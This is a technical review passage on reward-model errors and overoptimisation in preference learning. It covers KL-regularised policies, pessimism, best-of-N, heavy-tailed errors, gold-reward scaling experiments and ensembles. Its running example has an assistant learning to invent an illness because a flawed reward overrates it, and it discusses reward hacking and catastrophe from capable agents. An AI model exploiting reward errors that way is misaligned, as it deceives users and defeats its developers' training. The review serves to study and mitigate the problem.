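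In the email example, the true rewards are 2 for the honest reply, 1 for the rude one and −1 for the invented illness. Suppose r̂ scores them 1.5, 1 and 1.8. The assistant then invents an illness, and its true reward is 3 lower than it would be with the honest reply. The bound on this loss is 3.3, which is 0.5 for underrating the honest reply plus 2.8 for overrating the illness. Now suppose r̂ instead scores the honest reply and the illness 0.5 each and the rude reply 0. The largest error is 1.5, and an assistant that breaks the tie the wrong way loses 3, twice that error.

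Errors on other replies have no effect. For example, a score of −100 for the rude reply would change nothing, because neither policy uses it. The argument also holds when the learner maximises reward minus λ times the KL divergence from π0. A policy's penalty does not depend on the reward it is trained on, so the penalties cancel.

The learner can reduce the error on the best policy by asking for feedback on good replies. The error on the chosen policy is harder to control, since training selects replies partly because r̂ overrates them. Suppose 100 replies are equally good and r̂ scores each with an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The errors average about zero, but the reply with the highest score is overrated by about 2.5.

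### One overrated reply

Training data usually come from π0, so they can show that r̂ is accurate on the replies π0 tends to give, but not on the replies a new policy will give. Suppose every reply has a true reward of 0, and r̂ is right about all of them except one, which has probability 0.1% under π0 and which r̂ scores 10. The root-mean-square error under π0 is √(0.001 × 10²), or about 0.32, which looks small compared with 10. But the policy formed by multiplying each reply's probability under π0 by exp(r̂/λ) and rescaling can give this reply far more often than π0 does.

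| λ | Probability of the overrated reply | Average learned reward | KL divergence from π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 13% | 1.3 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 96% | 9.6 | 6.4 |

A policy that always gives the reply y has a divergence of log(1/π0(y)) from π0, which is 6.9 here. The reply takes over when its extra score exceeds 6.9λ, which happens when λ falls below about 1.45. A reply a thousand times rarer under π0 would still take over once λ fell below 0.72, so rarity gives only a little protection.

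Choosing the overrated reply doesn't lower the average true reward here, because that reply is as good as the others. If its true reward were −10 and r̂ still scored it 10, the policy's probabilities would be the same, the root-mean-square error would be 0.63, and at λ = 1 the average true reward would fall to −9.6. The error would be hard to detect from the data, because only about two of 1,000 comparisons between replies drawn from π0 would include the bad one.

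If no reply is more than k times as likely under a policy as under π0, the policy's average absolute error is at most k times π0's. The bound is exact in the table's last row, where k is 957 and the policy's average error, 9.6, is 957 times π0's average of 0.01.

### Pessimism and coverage

Zhu and colleagues construct a problem in which the policy based on the maximum likelihood estimate stays poor no matter how many answers the learner collects. Each of the four options has two features that matter, with true weights of −1 and 0.1.

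| Option | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | −0.9 |
| B | (1, 0) | −1 |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 |
| D | (0, 1) | 0.1 |

The raters compare A with B in all but one of the M questions, and B with C in the remaining one. Comparing A with B gives information only about the second weight, so the learner has just one answer from which to estimate the first. With probability σ(−1), or 27%, that answer favours B. The maximum likelihood estimate of the first weight is then positive, which puts A above D and B above C, so the learner picks A or B and loses at least 1. Its expected regret is at least 0.27 for any M, which is above the 0.1 in Zhu and colleagues' theorem.

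The remedy is pessimism. The learner computes the maximum likelihood estimate θ̂ and forms the set of all weights θ for which ‖θ − θ̂‖_Σ is within the estimation bound. This set contains the true weights with probability at least 1 − δ. The learner then scores each policy by its lowest expected reward over the set and chooses the policy with the highest score.

If the collection contains the true weights, the lowest reward of the chosen policy cannot exceed its true reward. Overrating the chosen policy then no longer contributes to regret, and only the error on the best policy remains. This gives

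regret ≤ C √((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²M)) × ‖Σ^(−1/2)(φ(π*) − v)‖,

where φ(π*) is the average feature list of the best policy's replies and v is a fixed list used as a baseline. The final factor measures *coverage*, or how well the questions span what the best policy does. If it stays bounded, regret shrinks like 1/√M. The data need not cover bad policies at all.

With C as the baseline, the factor for D in the four-option problem is about 1, because nearly every question gives information about the second weight. The factor for B is √M, which cancels the gain from more data, so the deduction for B never shrinks. Suppose the deduction for D is two standard errors, or about 4/√M. With 400 comparisons, D's reward after the deduction is typically 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, so the learner chooses C and gets 0.1 less reward than D would give. Beyond about 1,600 comparisons, it usually chooses D.

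The same guarantee holds with any other policy in place of π*, so if the data don't cover the best policy, the learner still does nearly as well as the best policy they do cover. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor on problems with the same coverage.

Pessimism protects against gaps in the data but not against systematic error, such as the raters' belief in the invented illness. It is also hard to apply to a neural network, where the lowest plausible reward is not simple to compute. Zhu and colleagues suggest that keeping the policy close to π0 can serve the same purpose. This is a cruder form of pessimism, because it penalizes replies that are rare under π0 whether or not raters have judged them.

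A learner that can choose its questions may be able to get the coverage it needs. Kong and Yang's agent explores before it has a reward, so it can also reuse the same exploration data for several tasks.

### Learning from the policy's own replies

Despite Zhu and colleagues' example, a learner can sometimes do well by taking r̂ at face value. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, studies such a learner and calls it greedy because it makes no allowance for uncertainty in r̂. In each round, the learner shows raters a few replies drawn from its current policy, refits r̂ to all the answers so far and reweights π0 by exp(r̂/λ). The loss in a round is the true reward given up by choosing the reply that r̂ scores highest instead of the best one. Kang proves that the total loss stays bounded, however many rounds the learner runs.

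The theorem needs three conditions.

- The raters' answers follow the assumed model, and the true reward is among the reward functions the learner can fit.
- This class of functions is *compact*, which here means roughly that the rewards are bounded and a finite number of functions can approximate all of them to any given precision.
- Every function in the class has a single best reply to each prompt, ahead of the rest by at least a fixed margin.

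Under these conditions, a reward function that ranks the wrong reply highest predicts the raters' answers worse than r* does by at least a fixed amount. The KL penalty keeps every reply's probability above a fixed fraction of its probability under π0, so raters keep seeing replies that distinguish the two functions. The chance that a wrong function still fits best then falls exponentially with the number of rounds, and the total loss is finite.

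Kang also proves that if the comparisons come from π0 in a single batch, the expected loss falls exponentially with the number of comparisons. Neither theorem covers the four-option problem, because its deciding question comes up only once, however large M is, and its class of reward functions includes some that rate all the options equally.

Drawing new comparisons from the current policy corrects overrating quickly. In the example with one overrated reply at λ = 1, about 83 of every 1,000 comparisons would set that reply against a different one, compared with 2 under π0. Underrating lasts much longer because the policy rarely produces the underrated reply. If r̂ scored a good reply 10 points too low and π0 gave it 0.1% of the time, the policy would produce it about once in 22 million draws.

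The size of Kang's bound reflects this slow correction. When raters compare pairs and the rewards lie between −B and B, the bound is proportional to exp(8B/λ), ignoring logarithmic factors. With B = 1, halving λ from 1 to 0.5 makes the bound about 3,000 times larger. The total loss is still finite, but the bound may be too large to be useful.

Kang's measure of loss also leaves out the replies the assistant gives while learning, which come from the randomised policy. According to Kang, the best earlier bound on that policy's total regret, measured with the KL penalty included, grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

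In a simulation with six possible replies, Kang ran the learner 50 times at each of three penalty strengths. The loss fell to almost zero well before round 100 of 200. One reward function in the fitted class gave every reply the same score, so the margin condition did not hold across the class. This suggests that the result may hold under a somewhat weaker condition, though it would not hold if raters preferred the invented illness.

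### How λ magnifies errors

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, give an exact formula for what training does to the true reward. Let w(y) be the number of times more likely reply y becomes, which is exp(r̂(y)/λ) divided by its average under π0. Then

E_π[r*] − E_π0[r*] = Cov_π0(r*, w).

The left-hand side is the average of r* × w minus the average of r*, both under π0. Since w averages 1 under π0, this difference is the covariance of r* and w. Training therefore helps if the replies it makes more likely tend to be the better ones.

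Suppose λ = 1 and r̂ is right about the honest and rude emails, but it gives the email with the invented illness a score of 2, which is 3 too high.

| Reply | Probability under π0 | r* | r̂ | w | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.20 | 2 | 2 | 1.46 | 0.29 |
| Rude | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Invented illness | 0.30 | −1 | 2 | 1.46 | 0.44 |

The average learned reward rises from 1.50 to 1.73, while the average true reward falls from 0.60 to 0.42. The stage in which the learned reward rises and the true reward falls is called *overoptimisation*. Training on r* with the same λ would have raised the true reward to 1.43.

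The covariance depends only on replies from π0 and their scores, so developers can estimate the possible gain in learned reward before they train a new policy. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that about 1,000 replies per prompt were usually enough, although the estimates converged more slowly for small λ. Rare replies with high scores have more effect on the estimate when λ is small, and a sample can miss them. For example, about 37% of samples of 1,000 would not include an overrated reply that has probability 0.1%. The estimated gain would then be zero, although exact training at λ = 1 would raise the learned reward by 9.6.

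By the same formula, a policy trained on r̂ is the policy trained on r* with each probability multiplied by exp((r̂ − r*)/λ) and then rescaled. For the invented illness, the multiplier is about 20 at λ = 1 and about 400 at λ = 0.5. Whether this does harm depends on which replies the errors favour. An error that is the same for every reply cancels in the rescaling. An error that favours good replies raises the true reward. For example, if r̂ is twice r*, the true reward rises, but the policy also moves further from π0.

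Errors that are independent of the true reward do not lower the true reward at a given λ, but they increase the divergence from π0. Suppose r* and the error are independent and normally distributed under π0, each with a variance of 1. Training on either r̂ or r* raises the true reward by 1/λ, but the divergence is 1/λ² with r̂ and half that with r*. At a fixed divergence K, training on r̂ therefore gives about 71% of the gain from training on r*. The true reward still never falls as λ decreases.

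For errors of any form, Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the loss is at most

(W/λ) × (standard deviation of r*) × (root-mean-square error of r̂),

with the last two factors measured under π0. If all rewards lie within a range of R points, W is at most exp(R/λ). The next table takes a range of 10 points and a standard deviation of 1.

| λ | W/λ | Root-mean-square error that guarantees a loss of at most 1 |
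|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 74 | 0.013 |
| 1 | 22,000 | 0.000045 |

Because the estimation error shrinks like 1/√M, moving from λ = 2 to λ = 1 with the same guarantee would take about 90,000 times as many comparisons. W is also at most 1 divided by the probability of the rarest reply. If that probability were 0.1%, W in the last row would fall to 1,000, but a language model can produce replies that are far less likely. These are worst-case figures, and the loss may be much smaller if the errors in r̂ are mostly on replies that training would not favour.

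Training also magnifies errors between groups of replies that raters never compare with each other. In an example from Monteiro Paes and colleagues, raters compare web-search answers only with other web-search answers, and answers from memory only with other answers from memory. If r̂ scored web-search answers 2 too high and answers from memory 2 too low, it would still predict the raters' choices perfectly, but training at λ = 1 would multiply the odds of choosing a web-search answer over one from memory by exp(4), or about 55. They argue that learners should collect information on how strong preferences are, though under the Bradley-Terry model, comparing answers across the two groups would also remove the error.

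### Averaging several reward models

Developers often train several reward models and average their scores, which is called *ensembling*. Monteiro Paes and colleagues use their error bound to show when this works. If n models are independent draws from a process whose average is exactly r*, the root-mean-square error of their average is at most proportional to 1/√n. For a fixed λ, the expected loss in true reward also shrinks at that rate.

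The condition that the models average to r* is hard to meet because models can share errors. Suppose each model has a root-mean-square error of 0.3 that it shares with the others and an independent error of 1. Averaging reduces the total error from 1.04 for one model to 0.44 for ten and 0.32 for a hundred, but the total stays above 0.3 however many models are averaged. If every model was trained on answers from raters who believed the invented illness, every model overrates it, and so does their average.

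Noise in the answers can also cause the same error in several models. Training ten models on the same comparisons with different random starting points averages out the effect of the starting points. But all ten are trained on the same mistaken answers, and they may all be wrong about replies that the comparisons do not cover. Training each model on an independent set of answers would make the noise independent, but would require ten times as many answers. Monteiro Paes and colleagues leave systematic bias for future work.

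An ensemble can also be used pessimistically, by giving each reply the lowest of its ten scores. This penalises replies on which the models disagree, since disagreement may indicate poor coverage. It does not help with errors that all ten models share.

### Errors in ranking and errors in size

Best-of-N draws N replies from π0 and keeps the one with the highest r̂. It uses only the order of the scores, so doubling all of them would not change which reply it keeps. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty also uses their size.

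Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that best-of-N came close to the highest learned reward possible for any given divergence. On a safety task, its greatest gain in learned reward was 2.72, compared with a theoretical limit of 2.76. The best runs of two reinforcement learning algorithms, GRPO and PPO, reached 2.12 and 2.08. These gains measure how well each method optimises the learned reward r̂, not whether the replies improved.

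Best-of-N can make a reply at most N times as likely as it was under π0. The overrated reply, which has probability 0.1% under π0, is chosen whenever it is among the N candidates, whether r̂ overrates it by 1 point or by 1,000. This happens about 1% of the time when N is 10, 10% when N is 100 and 63% when N is 1,000.

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) measures reward models by *ranking error*, the probability that r̂ and r* disagree about which of two replies from π0 is better. If only one of them gives the two replies equal reward, that counts as half a disagreement. The paper shows that ranking error and squared error do not bound each other. For example, if r̂ is 100 times r*, the ranking is perfect but the squared error can be very large.

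For the opposite case, suppose one reply in ten is excellent and the rest have true rewards within 0.005 of each other. If r̂ randomly adds 0.01 to the true reward or subtracts 0.01 from it, its root-mean-square error is only 0.01. But it misorders a quarter of the pairs of ordinary replies, so its ranking error is about 20%.

Sriraman and Block measure performance by the *win rate*, how often the chosen reply beats a fresh reply from π0. They bound how far this win rate can fall below any target policy's by two terms. The first is N times the ranking error, up to a logarithmic factor. It grows with N because, with more candidates, the chosen reply is more likely to be one that r̂ misranks. The second shrinks as N grows and depends on how much more often the target policy gives its replies than π0 does. They prove that, with the best N, no other method that selects from samples of π0 can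 do much better in the worst case.

They also propose drawing N replies and picking at random from the top 1/k of them, which keeps errors from growing with N. For large N, no reply can become more than about k times as likely as under π0, so with k = 10 the overrated reply appears about 1% of the time even if the learner draws a million candidates. The disadvantage is that the same limit applies to good replies. The honest email has probability 0.2 under π0, so with an accurate r̂ the assistant gives it only 60% of the time when k = 3, and every time when k = 5.

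The win rate doesn't measure how bad a mistake is. If the overrated reply has a true reward of −1,000,000 and all the others have 0, the ranking error is only about 0.2%. Best-of-10 picks that reply 1% of the time, which lowers the win rate by about half a percentage point and the expected true reward by 10,000. Sriraman and Block prove that for any method of selecting replies, there is a problem with an arbitrarily small ranking error and an arbitrarily large expected loss.

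Some researchers consider the win rate a more natural goal than expected reward because raters usually provide only comparisons. This is reasonable for an assistant whose worst reply is merely unhelpful. But for an agent that might do something disastrous once in a thousand attempts, a low rate of ranking errors gives little reassurance.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The overrated reply in the earlier example was wrong by 10 points. Some error distributions have no practical limit on how large a rare error can be, and a KL penalty can then fail completely. [Kwa and colleagues made this argument in 2024.]

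Suppose r̂ overrates a share 1/t² of π0's replies by more than t. This error distribution is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that large errors become rare slowly. Consider a policy that usually answers as π0 does, but with a small probability p draws from those overrated replies. Its divergence from π0 is at most p log(t²), and, ignoring differences in true reward, it raises the learned reward by at least about pt. If the budget K is 0.1, the learner can set p to 0.1 / log(t²).

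| t | Probability p | Learned reward gained, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.1% | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.54% | 54 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.36% | 3,600 |

The learned reward can grow without limit even though more than 98% of the replies still come from π0. If the true rewards lie in a limited range, their average barely changes, so training produces a very high learned reward and no real improvement. Replacing the budget with a penalty doesn't help because, for any λ, pt exceeds λp log(t²) once t is large enough.

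If the share of large errors falls exponentially, as exp(−t/s), the divergence is about pt/s, and each unit of divergence adds only about s units of learned reward. When λ is above s, the penalty for the move therefore exceeds the gain. Normally distributed errors have even thinner tails, so any positive λ gives a well-defined policy, as in the case with independent errors above.

A language model can produce only finitely many replies of a given length, so the reward error always has a maximum, though it may be very large. The argument still applies up to that maximum. Capping r̂ also limits how much any reply can gain, but with a cap of 10 points, the reply with probability 0.1% could still dominate the policy at λ = 1.

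### Capable agents and fixed objectives

So far the agent has only reweighted replies that π0 already gives. An agent that acts in the world may find ways of raising its score that nobody anticipated. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that a capable enough agent in a complex environment will tend to cause a catastrophe if it pursues a fixed *consequentialist* objective, one that depends on the outcomes of its actions. The paper gives conditions under which this provably happens. Simple or random behaviour is safe under the same conditions, so the danger comes from the agent's competence.

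They accept that most known examples of agents exploiting a flawed objective are benign, and that designers can usually fix the problem by changing the objective. Their result concerns an objective that stays the same while the agent becomes more capable. They find that avoiding catastrophe then requires limiting the agent's capabilities, and that the right limit also produces valuable outcomes. They apply this conclusion to any objective that current industrial methods produce, which would include a reward fitted to comparisons.

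The KL penalty gives a small-scale analogy. When the overrated reply has a true reward of −10, π0 almost never gives it, and the policy becomes dangerous only as λ falls and r̂ has more influence. Penalising divergence from π0 is one way to limit how far an agent optimises its objective, but capability can also be limited in other ways.

The argument depends on the objective being fixed. In Kang's method, raters keep judging the learner's newest replies, so if r̂ overrates one, the next round can correct its score. This works if a bad reply does limited harm and the raters recognise it as bad. It does not protect against an action that is catastrophic the first time the agent takes it.

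## Experiments in which the true reward is known

Overoptimisation is expensive to measure with human raters, because experimenters would have to pay people to judge the policy's replies at every stage of training, and detecting a small change takes a great many judgements. Researchers therefore often replace the raters with a fixed reward function, the *gold* reward, and treat it as r*. For language models, the gold reward is usually a large reward model already trained on human preferences. For simulated robots, it is the reward that came with the task.

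Researchers use the gold reward to label M pairs of replies, then fit a learned reward r̂, usually a much smaller model, to those labels alone. They optimise a policy against r̂ and score the policy's replies with the gold reward. Because gold scores require only computation, researchers can plot both rewards as the policy moves away from π0.

### The rise and fall of the gold reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the founding study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their true reward, which they called the gold reward, was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies, always marking the reply with the higher score as preferred, so the labels contained no noise. They set aside a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained learned rewards of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter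 policy against each learned reward, once by best-of-N and once by reinforcement learning.

With both methods, the gold reward rose, peaked and then fell while the learned reward kept rising. Writing d for √K, Gao and colleagues fitted the gain in gold reward with two formulas:

- best-of-N: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how quickly errors in r̂ reduce the gain. If α is 0.6 and β is 0.1 for best-of-N, the gain peaks at 0.9 when K = 9 and falls back to zero at K = 36. Halving β doubles the highest gain to 1.8 and moves the peak to K = 36.

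Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing data for N up to 1,000. They then ran the experiment up to N = 60,000, and the formula predicted the result well. Under the usual formula for the divergence of best-of-N, K = log N − (N − 1)/N, this raised the maximum divergence from about 6 to about 10.

α and β changed smoothly with the size of the learned reward, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of its number of parameters. The size of the policy mattered less. A policy of 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold reward than the smaller policy and gained less from training, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same K.

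Normally distributed errors that are independent of the true reward could not have caused the fall, so some of the errors in r̂ must have been of another kind. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to replies unlike any in the training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the data, r̂ may keep rewarding length even when extra length no longer helps.

Two of their results complicate the use of K as a budget. Reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-N for the same gain, so the two methods need different budgets. When they added a KL penalty to reinforcement learning, the gold reward still depended only on how far the policy had moved. The penalty had the same effect as stopping early, although they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

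They also varied M, the number of comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000, the learned rewards predicted the labels barely better than chance. Above that, more comparisons gave higher gold rewards and less overoptimisation. New comparisons helped more than repeated passes over the same ones. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons reduced it only to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 reduced it to 0.655. But α and β followed no clean rule as M grew, so developers could not use the results to work out how far to optimise with the data they had.

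### A law for the number of comparisons

Four years later, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed such a rule. Their theorem describes a very large set of replies whose rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. Each reply is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The learner sees M comparisons, chosen without knowledge of the prompt or the rewards, and then picks a reply with a policy whose divergence from π0 is at most K. Here π0 takes no account of the rewards. The policy's gain in true reward over π0 satisfies

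gain ≤ s √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The proof deals with K and M separately. For K, it uses a standard inequality for KL divergence, which implies that t times the gain is at most K plus the logarithm of the average of exp(t × (reward − mean)) under π0, for any t > 0. For normal rewards that logarithm is at most t²s²/2, so the gain is at most K/t + ts²/2. Setting t = √(2K)/s minimizes this bound and gives s√(2K).

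M comparisons involve at most 2M replies, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The learner has no information about any other reply, so it can only expect the average reward from it. Even with the exact reward of every judged reply, the learner could do no better than the best of about 2pM normal draws. On average, the best of m draws is at most s√(2 log m) above the mean.

Aouad and colleagues also prove that a learner can get close to this limit. The learner compares every pair in a fixed set of about √(2M) replies once, which reveals their full order. For a new prompt, it picks the highest-ranked relevant reply that the budget allows. When K and M are large, the gain is within a factor of about √2 of the upper bound. The same holds with Bradley-Terry noise, because each reply is compared many times and the noise in its share of wins averages out. For smaller K and M, noise lowers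 the guaranteed gain by a factor that depends on the size of the noise relative to s.

The very slow √log M growth in Aouad and colleagues' model is consistent with Zhu and colleagues' result that regret shrinks like 1/√M, because the two models make different assumptions about how rewards are related. Zhu and colleagues assume that every reward depends on the same d features, so each comparison improves the estimate for all replies. In Aouad and colleagues' model, knowing one reply's reward doesn't help estimate any other's. More comparisons help only by adding to the list of judged replies, and the best of a longer list is only slightly better.

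Increasing the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000 raises √log M from 2.53 to 3.55. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, this 500-fold increase in comparisons would raise it by 40%. Another 500-fold increase, to 150 million, would add 22%, and doubling the 300,000 would add less than 3%.

The theorem also suggests that the budget K should grow like log(pM), since a smaller K gives up possible gain, while a larger one adds nothing and risks overoptimisation. Doubling the number of comparisons M should therefore raise K by 0.69, and multiplying it by 500 should raise K by 6.2, whatever p is. For best-of-N, N should grow in proportion to M. The level of K is harder to set because it depends on p, a simplified measure of how far comparisons carry over between prompts. With 300,000 comparisons, log(pM) is 12.6 if p is 1 and 8.0 if p is 0.01.

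To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and learned reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They took 1,000 prompts that people had typed into a public chatbot-comparison site and paired up 600 replies to each, giving 300 comparisons per prompt. They fitted learned rewards on ten amounts of data between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then applied each one to 128 new prompts with 8,192 replies apiece. For each amount of data M, they recorded the highest average gold reward reached at any strength of optimisation, and fitted these peaks with a + b × f(M) for four choices of f.

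The table shows the share of the variation (R²) that each choice explains when the policy reweights π0 by exp(r̂/λ). Best-of-N gave nearly the same figures.

| Learned reward | Labels | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Noise-free | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.795 | 0.564 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 | 0.527 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | 0.953 | 0.948 | 0.734 | 0.502 |
| 4B | Noise-free | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

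The data clearly rule out a gain that grows in proportion to M or √M. They are much weaker evidence on whether the gain follows √log M or log M, because the two have almost the same shape over this range. A straight line in log M that joins the ends of the √log M curve differs from it by at most about 4% of the total rise. With noise-free labels, statistical tests favoured √log M for the two larger learned rewards but found no difference for the smallest one.

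For the noisy runs, Aouad and colleagues drew each label from the Bradley-Terry model, and 33.6% of the labels differed from the noise-free ones. The fit was slightly looser. They think this is because averaging out the noise takes more comparisons. Under this model, most of the wrong labels fall on pairs that are close in reward, where a wrong label matters little.

The experiment tests the rule for K less directly than the rule for M. The largest N was 8,192, which gives a divergence of about 8, so the experiment could not test a budget of 12.6. Aouad and colleagues did not train a policy, and only selected or reweighted replies already drawn from π0. They increased M by adding prompts, so the larger datasets were also more varied. However, the law fitted well even though the gold scores were visibly not normal on the four prompts they examined.

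### Wrong labels in control tasks

Researchers in simulated robotics have looked more closely at how the oracle errs. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark in which a program plays the oracle and compares short clips of behaviour. One version always prefers the clip with the higher true reward. The others each add one imperfection:

- Bradley-Terry noise;
- a 10% chance of reversing any answer;
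- skipping pairs in which neither clip shows the wanted behaviour;
- calling close pairs equal;
- short-sightedness, which gives more weight to the end of a clip.

Lee and colleagues tested two algorithms on a walking figure, a four-legged robot and two robot-arm tasks. Both did fairly well when the answers were correct but often did poorly with Bradley-Terry noise or reversed answers. On the four-legged robot, an oracle that could skip pairs or call them equal was more useful than one that always picked the better clip. This supports Christiano and colleagues' decision to offer raters those options.

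The algorithms fitted the Bradley-Terry model without allowing for random mistakes, which helps explain why a few reversed answers did so much harm. If an oracle ranks clips correctly but reverses one answer in ten, the better clip wins 90% of the time, however large the gap in reward. Under the model, a 90% win rate for any single pair corresponds to a gap of log 9, or about 2.2, so the fit understates large differences and exaggerates small ones.

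Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, cite the benchmark as showing that 10% wrong answers reduce the performance of PEBBLE, the better of the two algorithms, by 20%. Their own method keeps a set of candidate rewards and removes those that disagree with the oracle. If a single disagreement were enough to remove a candidate, one wrong answer would permanently remove the true reward. They therefore process answers in batches and tolerate some disagreement within each batch. With batches of ten and a tolerance of 20%, a candidate is kept if it agrees with at least eight answers.

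They compared this method with PEBBLE's way of learning rewards and reversed a chosen share of the answers. The table gives the true reward each method achieved, averaged over five runs. The number after each task is the score a planner reached using the true reward.

| Task | Method | 0% wrong | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole (148.6) | PEBBLE's | 143.3 | 101.4 | 52.3 | 42.8 |
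| | Batch cutting | 137.8 | 137.0 | 130.7 | 111.3 |
| Walking (472.9) | PEBBLE's | 444.4 | 421.2 | 401.8 | 277.0 |
| | Batch cutting | 459.4 | 441.4 | 447.1 | 417.2 |
| Humanoid standing up (210.1) | PEBBLE's | 107.0 | 85.6 | 84.2 | 69.3 |
| | Batch cutting | 134.7 | 148.0 | 117.9 | 106.5 |

With 10% wrong answers, the older method lost 29% of its score on the pole, 5% on walking and 20% on the humanoid, so a single figure would hide large differences between tasks. Batch cutting held up much better, but the test suited it because Xie and colleagues set the tolerance equal to the actual share of wrong answers. Their guarantee requires that no batch exceed that tolerance. If each answer were independently wrong 20% of the time, about 32% of batches of ten would contain more than two wrong answers, and any such batch would remove the true reward. A generous tolerance is safer. On the walking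 task with 20% wrong answers, raising the tolerance to 30% did little harm, while setting it to zero lowered performance sharply.

Another approach changes the loss that the learner minimises. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, replace the logarithm with a bounded function. Let h be the hyperbolic tangent of a constant times the predicted reward gap, so that h is close to 1 when r̂ strongly favours the better option and close to −1 when it strongly favours the worse one. A correct label costs 1 − h and a reversed one costs 1 + h. If a share η of labels is reversed, the expected cost is

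(1 − η)(1 − h) + η(1 + h) = 1 − (1 − 2η)h.

If η is below one half, the loss is lowest when h is as high as possible, as it is without errors. Muslimani and colleagues prove that noisy and clean labels lead to the same best reward even if η varies from pair to pair. The proof assumes that some reward function available to the learner agrees with every clean label, and it applies in the limit where the constant becomes very large.

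In that limit, the loss depends only on which option scores higher, so the learner can't use the oracle's inconsistency to infer the size of the gaps between options. The theorem also doesn't apply to the raters who prefer the invented illness, because they are wrong 60% of the time.

In the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7, Muslimani and colleagues fitted a reward to 1,429 comparisons that ranked drives by lap time. Agents trained on the reward fitted with the bounded loss averaged 270.7 seconds per lap, against 277.7 with the usual loss. The usual loss gave progress along the track a weight of only 0.5, compared with 7.0 under the bounded loss, because a minority of comparisons that the model could not fit had as much influence as all the rest. In the game Lunar Lander, with 148 comparisons by one person, agents landed successfully 70% of the time with the bounded loss and 50% with the usual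 loss, but the difference was not statistically significant. Neither experiment reversed labels at a known rate, so they support the noise theorem only indirectly.

### Ensembles

Averaging the scores of several reward models reduces the errors they do not share, and taking the lowest score is a form of pessimism. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) were the first to use ensembles against overoptimisation in language models, in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They used a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters and ensembles of five learned reward models, trained on the same labels with different random seeds. In half of the experiments they reversed 25% of the labels, because human raters often disagree at about that rate. This is equivalent to making half of the labels random, which by the earlier calculation quadruples the number needed to settle a close pair.

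They combined the five scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement between the models. With best-of-N up to 12,500 candidates, ensembles improved the final gold reward by up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. The lowest score and the disagreement penalty showed no overoptimisation. The plain average did overoptimise with noisy labels, because one model that greatly overrates a reply can raise the average enough to get it chosen.

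Overoptimisation was harder to prevent with reinforcement learning. The two cautious ways of combining scores reduced it, but eliminated it only when Coste and colleagues added a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01. A single learned reward needed a weight of 0.2 to stop overoptimising, which reduced performance considerably.

Ensembles helped most when the labels were noisy, which is a little surprising because all five models learned from the same wrong labels. Much of the resulting error must have differed between models, perhaps because each one fitted the wrong labels differently.

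Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles did better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in the fine-tuning seed. Both kinds beat single models. But even the more varied ensembles left several forms of reward hacking in place, because all the members had similar error patterns. The better results of Coste and colleagues are compatible with this because they measured average gold reward, which can rise while a policy learns a bad behavior that all five reward models score highly.

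Later work has mostly tried to reduce the computation that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) puts three scoring layers on top of one shared network. Measured by a gold reward model with 6.7 billion parameters, this led to less overoptimisation than the usual method. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews other variants, including averaging the parameters of several models into one and sending each prompt to specialised sub-models, which generally makes scoring slower.

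### Updating the learned reward as the policy moves

Ensembles accept that r̂ will be wrong about unfamiliar replies and try to limit the damage. The alternative is to refit r̂ as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula for reinforcement learning implies if developers collect fresh labels along the way. Suppose they split a total distance d into k equal rounds, and that α and β stay the same in every round. Each round gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), so the total is

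d(α − β log d + β log k).

Using four rounds instead of one would add 1.39βd to the true reward. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, and it cannot hold when the number of rounds, k, is very large, because the formula breaks down over very short distances.

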